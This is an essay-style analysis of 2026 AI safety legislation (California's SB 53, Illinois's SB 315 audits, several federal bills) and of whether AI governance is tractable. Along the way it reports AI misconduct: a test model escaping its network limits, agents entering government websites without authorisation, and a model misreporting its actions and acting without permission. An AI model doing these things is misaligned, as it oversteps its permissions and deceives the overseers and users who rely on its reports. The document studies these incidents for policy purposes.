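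The September pause also followed incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) traces it to a test in which a model that wasn't supposed to have internet access exploited a flaw in the network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) instead connects it to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Neither outlet mentions a legal duty to pause. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had more safeguards, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

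OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to explain. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Korea Times reports that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes acted without their permission. OpenAI cited no law in the statements the Associated Press quotes, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the decision as OpenAI's choice.

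Companies like to present such decisions as voluntary, so OpenAI's silence about the law is weak evidence that the law didn't matter. At least three other explanations are plausible:

- **Customers.** A business that lets an agent pay invoices needs to know which ones it has paid. A model that misreports its own actions is a bad product, and OpenAI could have shelved it for commercial reasons alone.
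- **Frontier AI law.** If the EU's code, which OpenAI signed, or the company's own framework under SB 53 ruled out the release, a legal duty supported the decision.
- **General law.** At about the same time, Florida asked a court for a preliminary injunction, with demands that included a ban on developing new models without additional safeguards. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. Releasing a model with known faults would have given both states more evidence.

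A disclosure duty could also have influenced the release decision indirectly. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment with the model, and a developer might rather delay a model than publish an embarrassing result. In this case the effect was probably small, since OpenAI was publishing system cards before the law existed.

Publicity influenced OpenAI in 2026, but little of it came from the new laws. Hugging Face announced the July attack because it was the victim. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation. One breach happened in June, but OpenAI didn't tell Australia until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. After Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach, OpenAI apologised and agreed to send a senior executive to a committee hearing. Exposure changed what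 the company did within days, which supports the idea behind disclosure laws. The case also suggests that SB 53 would do more if it required companies to disclose incidents like this one.

### What would a good test of SB 53 measure?

The number of published frameworks is the easiest thing to count, but it says little about conduct. A better test would measure what staff do and what happens as a result:

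- the share of promised safety tests that staff finish before release;
- the number of days that outside evaluators have with a model, and what access they get;
- the share of agent runs that somebody or something monitors;
- the time between discovering an incident and telling the people affected;
- how often models get into systems they have no permission to use.

The number of reported escapes can mislead, because companies that look harder find more. Suppose a developer's models escape 20 times a year. If its monitoring catches half of the escapes, it reports 10. If better monitoring catches 90%, it reports 18 and looks worse, even though its models escape no more often. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of runs from each year with the same method. Anthropic has already searched its past runs for such cases, but other developers would have to use the same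 definition for their results to be comparable.

The test also needs a baseline from before July 2025, when SB 53 gained its transparency rules, because companies may have started preparing then. It would also have to separate the effects of SB 53 from those of the EU's code and the Hugging Face attack. Meta is covered by SB 53 but never signed the code, so its stronger 2026 framework is easier to attribute to California than a similar change at OpenAI would be. However, Meta is only one company, and its rivals were also pushing it to improve.

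Researchers could also compare models within the same company. SB 53's reports cover only models above its compute threshold, so a company's smaller models can serve as a comparison group. Suppose a developer tested its largest models for 30 days before the law and 40 days after it, while testing of its smaller models rose from 20 days to 22. The estimated effect of the law would be the 10-day increase for the largest models minus the 2-day increase for the smaller ones, or 8 days. This estimate would be too high if the largest models had also become more dangerous, because the developer would have had its own reasons to test them for longer.

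The small number of companies limits any such study. Suppose SB 53's main duties cover six developers and that, without the law, each would have had an even chance of lengthening its testing. If all six lengthened it, that would be fairly convincing evidence of an effect, because it would happen by luck only about 1.6% of the time. If only five did, the evidence wouldn't be convincing, because at least five would do so by luck about 11% of the time. Even six out of six would be weaker evidence than the 1.6% figure implies, because developers copy one another and respond to the same accidents.

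Companies hold most of the records that would show whether disclosure laws change what they do. SB 53 makes developers keep unredacted copies of what they publish, but it doesn't require them to keep test logs or share those logs with researchers. California could add both requirements without burdening developers much, since they probably keep many of these logs already. Without these requirements, researchers in 2030 could establish what each company had promised in 2026 but would have to rely on the company's own account of much of what it did.

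## Does the weakness of these laws show that AI governance is intractable?

A problem is intractable, in the sense that matters here, if further effort on it achieves very little. The argument that AI governance is intractable starts from laws like SB 53 and ends with advice on how people should spend their time and money:

1. The enacted laws constrain frontier developers only weakly.
2. The causes will last, because companies lobby, legislators lack expertise, and states and countries compete with each other.
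3. Later laws will therefore be weak too.
4. So people who want to reduce the risks of AI should put their effort into technical safety work, such as research into controlling models, instead of into laws.

The claim that these laws only weakly constrain frontier developers fits SB 53 fairly well and the EU's rules less well. It is harder to tell whether the causes of that weakness will last, and whether the advice would follow even if they did.

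### Who accepts the argument, and how much of it

The whole argument is hard to find in print, though several writers accept parts of it. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* that humanity couldn't simply decide not to build it, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. But he thought technical research was failing too, and he has since called for an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI training.

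Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, including in AI safety. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he expects a strong standalone AI bill to remain very hard to pass, and thinks the measures Congress can pass without the president's support won't be enough. Yet he concludes that some people should draft excellent legislation now, so that it is ready when politicians want it.

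In September 2026 Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with outsiders verifying it, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. KTVU reports that they didn't see the pact as a replacement for government action.

The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, agrees that strong bills will fail but welcomes that outcome. Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* predicts that the threat of a presidential veto will hold off heavy regulation and leave room for narrow bills. Cato also worries that a government with broad power to shut down models would use that power against companies it disliked.

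On the other side, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that will inform later policies. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI were too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down. She listed technologies that societies had held back, such as nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering.

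### Have the causes lasted?

Lobbying clearly weakened SB 53 in 2025, but industry groups have lost several fights since. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information.

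That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but may not fit the hijacking of the German wiki, where the agents stole nothing. The proposal, as worded in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also includes a duty to monitor, but no express duty to report what the monitoring finds. OpenAI had strong reasons to improve its monitoring after July anyway, so the new duty might not constrain it.

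AI Central describes this as companies writing the rules they ask for. It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and the senators drafting a bill all proposed audits, assessments or embedded evaluators, but none of these deals directly with how test environments are engineered, which is where the failure happened. This criticism is partly unfair to OpenAI, which in August also asked for security requirements to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

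The charge is stronger against the definitions that companies propose. Cato reports that a draft bill Anthropic pitched to lawmakers defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. Cato favors these thresholds because a clear line limits the government's discretion, but the Hugging Face attack fell far below them. A weak first law can therefore shape the next one by supplying its definitions.

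Companies sometimes propose rules that would constrain them. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A compulsory wait would constrain Anthropic whenever it would otherwise have moved faster. Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on uncontrollable AI instead.

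**Expertise** is less scarce than people who make this argument assume. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the main House bill on frontier AI, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a bill of his own, has a degree in computer science. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November.

Even expert legislators can write a bill that fails to cover the incidents it is meant to address. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Wiblin expects expertise to matter less after a bigger disaster, because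 many more legislators would join the debate and the typical one would know less.

Rivalry among American states hasn't led them to undercut each other so far. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. Rivalry between countries is a bigger obstacle, and Amodei gives it as a reason not to pause AI development altogether. But it also creates support for some binding rules. Wiblin suggests that a law forcing companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft could win 70 or more votes in the Senate. Such a law could require much more than SB 53, which only makes developers describe their security.

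### The president

President Trump's consistent opposition to binding rules, which is missing from the list of causes, has been the biggest obstacle since SB 53. In September, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. His executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

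The White House accord of 29 September followed the same approach. Its signatories promised more than SB 53 requires, including an outside auditor, but Trump could only call the accord morally binding. The accord is good evidence for the pessimists if Congress treats it as a substitute for law. It could also help their opponents, because a company that has hired an auditor has less reason to oppose a law requiring one.

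The White House has also stopped a state bill, Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. In February the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Four months later its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

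Unlike the other causes, Trump's opposition has a probable end date, because he can veto bills only until January 2029. That is a short time in the history of regulation, but someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable by 2028 would reasonably treat his opposition as permanent.

### Have later state laws been stronger?

Illinois shows that a legislature can strengthen California's template. SB 315 passed on 27 May 2026, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). It requires the yearly independent audit that California's legislators cut from SB 53 the year before. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

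Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July, three days before the Hugging Face incident began, so the attack can't be why legislators kept the audits.

The audits will check whether a developer follows its own safety protocols, as the law firm Akerman explains. An auditor should catch developer A from the earlier example, which promised an outside test and skipped it, but would pass developer B, which promised only a review by its own staff. Audits therefore make promises harder to break but don't require developers to promise more, and they could make companies more cautious about what they promise.

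Illinois regulates what auditors can see and requires publication of the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The publication rule could matter most, because some employers covered by New York City's hiring law paid for audits and then kept them private, which Illinois developers shouldn't be able to do. The developer still chooses and hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it.

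California has moved more slowly on audits. In September 2026, a day after OpenAI dropped its opposition, Newsom signed two bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither appears to require frontier developers to hire one. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models, so an audit law can remove one constraint while adding another.

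The proposals to amend SB 53 go further. Newsom has asked for advice on mandatory verification, and in November the state recommended legislation with safety and security standards. If the Legislature enacts these proposals, California will have replaced part of its disclosure law with rules of conduct within about two years. They are still recommendations, however, and legislators removed many of SB 53's stricter provisions in the last weeks before it passed.

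### The federal bills

By mid-September, Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI safety before the midterm elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. The November elections then gave Democrats both chambers from January 2027, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

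The table lists the main proposals. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would add to SB 53 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Independent audits; the Commerce Department could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Developers must be able to shut systems down; the Department of Homeland Security could order it, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defiance | Introduced in July; in committee |
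| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | The National Security Agency reviews models for up to 60 days before release | Introduced in November; in committee |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Outside checks and emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline published in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A pause on advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in September |

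Four of the five would let the federal government halt or hold back a model, a power that no California official has under SB 53, and the fifth would pause advanced AI development. The first three have sponsors from both parties, as does the outline in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). However, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its review deadline.

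The FRONTIER Act may lose its bipartisan support as it gets stronger. Obernolte's version would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's rewrite would keep any state law that is stricter, expand incident reporting, and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

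Getting enough votes in Congress is hard but not hopeless. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if Democrats are united, they would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

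Legislators can avoid some of this by adding AI provisions to bills that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. Even so, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. The article predicts that hearings and investigations will have more effect. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but the request isn't legally binding.

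Republicans have offered narrower bills that might pass more easily. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, one would create a board that investigates major cyber incidents, including attacks involving AI, but has no regulatory power. The board wouldn't constrain developers directly, but it would produce independent accounts of incidents, which SB 53 doesn't.

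### Is more effort on weak laws wasted?

Even if the pessimists are right and the next few laws are weak, it wouldn't follow that people should leave governance for technical work. 80,000 Hours judges how solvable a problem is by the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. We can infer from a weak law that much of the problem remains, but not how much of it more effort would solve.

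Suppose a law with proper verification would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and that spending $10 million on drafting and advocacy would raise the law's chance of passing from 10% to 12%. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Gain if the law passes | Rise in its chance of passing | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current laws are weak, and effort helps | 1 percentage point | 2 points | 0.02 points |
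| Current laws already give nine-tenths of the benefit | 0.1 points | 2 points | 0.002 points |
| Current laws are weak, and politics is stuck | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.001 points |

Weak laws are compatible with both the best and the worst case for governance work. Which case holds depends on whether effort changes the chance of passing a better law, and we can't tell that from the text of SB 53.

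The comparison with technical work also depends on law. Suppose another $10 million makes researchers 5 percentage points more likely to invent a reliable way to monitor agents, and that this method would cut the risk by 1 point if every leading developer used it. If the method slows models down, so that there is only a 40% chance they would all adopt it voluntarily, the expected gain is 0.02 points, the same as in the top row. A law that made them all use it would raise the gain to 0.05 points. Technical work helps law too, because auditors need reliable tests. And a lawyer who gives up on legislation won't necessarily become a useful machine-learning researcher.

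The best argument for pessimism is that even a strong law is worth little if it takes effect after the danger arrives. Illinois's audits start 18 months after the governor signed the act. If Congress passed a similar law in June 2027 with the same delay, its audits would begin in December 2028. Wiblin cites evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. Laws don't have to be that slow, though, since Lieu's bill would require rules within 90 days.

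Wiblin recommends preparing for another shocking incident. He thinks one could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and that the days and weeks afterwards could settle AI policy for years. The history of other industries gives him some support. The US drug law of 1906 let companies sell medicines without first showing that they were safe. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required proof of safety before sale. But the country's 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which made it very hard for regulators to ban even asbestos, stayed weak for 40 years. Strengthening the drug law also took 32 years and a disaster, which is a poor model for a technology whose worst accidents might kill far more people.

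### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful evidence would be a strict duty passed without a shock to prompt it, because it would show that steady work can achieve something on its own. Illinois's audit rule is the nearest example so far, though the audits haven't started and will check only whether companies keep their own promises. If legislators postpone the audits again, as Colorado's did with their act before replacing it, the case for pessimism will be stronger.

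California offers a good test in 2027. Researchers could compare the first draft of any bill based on the November recommendations with the version the governor signs, as they already can with the July and September 2025 texts of SB 53. Most voters now favour more regulation and OpenAI has asked for some, so if legislators still remove compulsory verification in the last weeks, lobbying is probably a lasting cause of weak laws. If the requirement survives, that would count against this claim, but it wouldn't show that extra effort made the difference, since the July attack might have been enough.

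Separating the effects of advocacy from the effects of events requires comparing states. Legislators in many states saw the same news in 2026, but those in some states had much more help from advocates and technical experts. If the states with more help passed stricter laws than similar states without it, further effort would probably achieve a good deal. The comparison would have to account for advocates choosing states where they already expected to win. It should also include failed bills, such as Utah's, because counting only enacted laws would make advocacy look more successful than it was.
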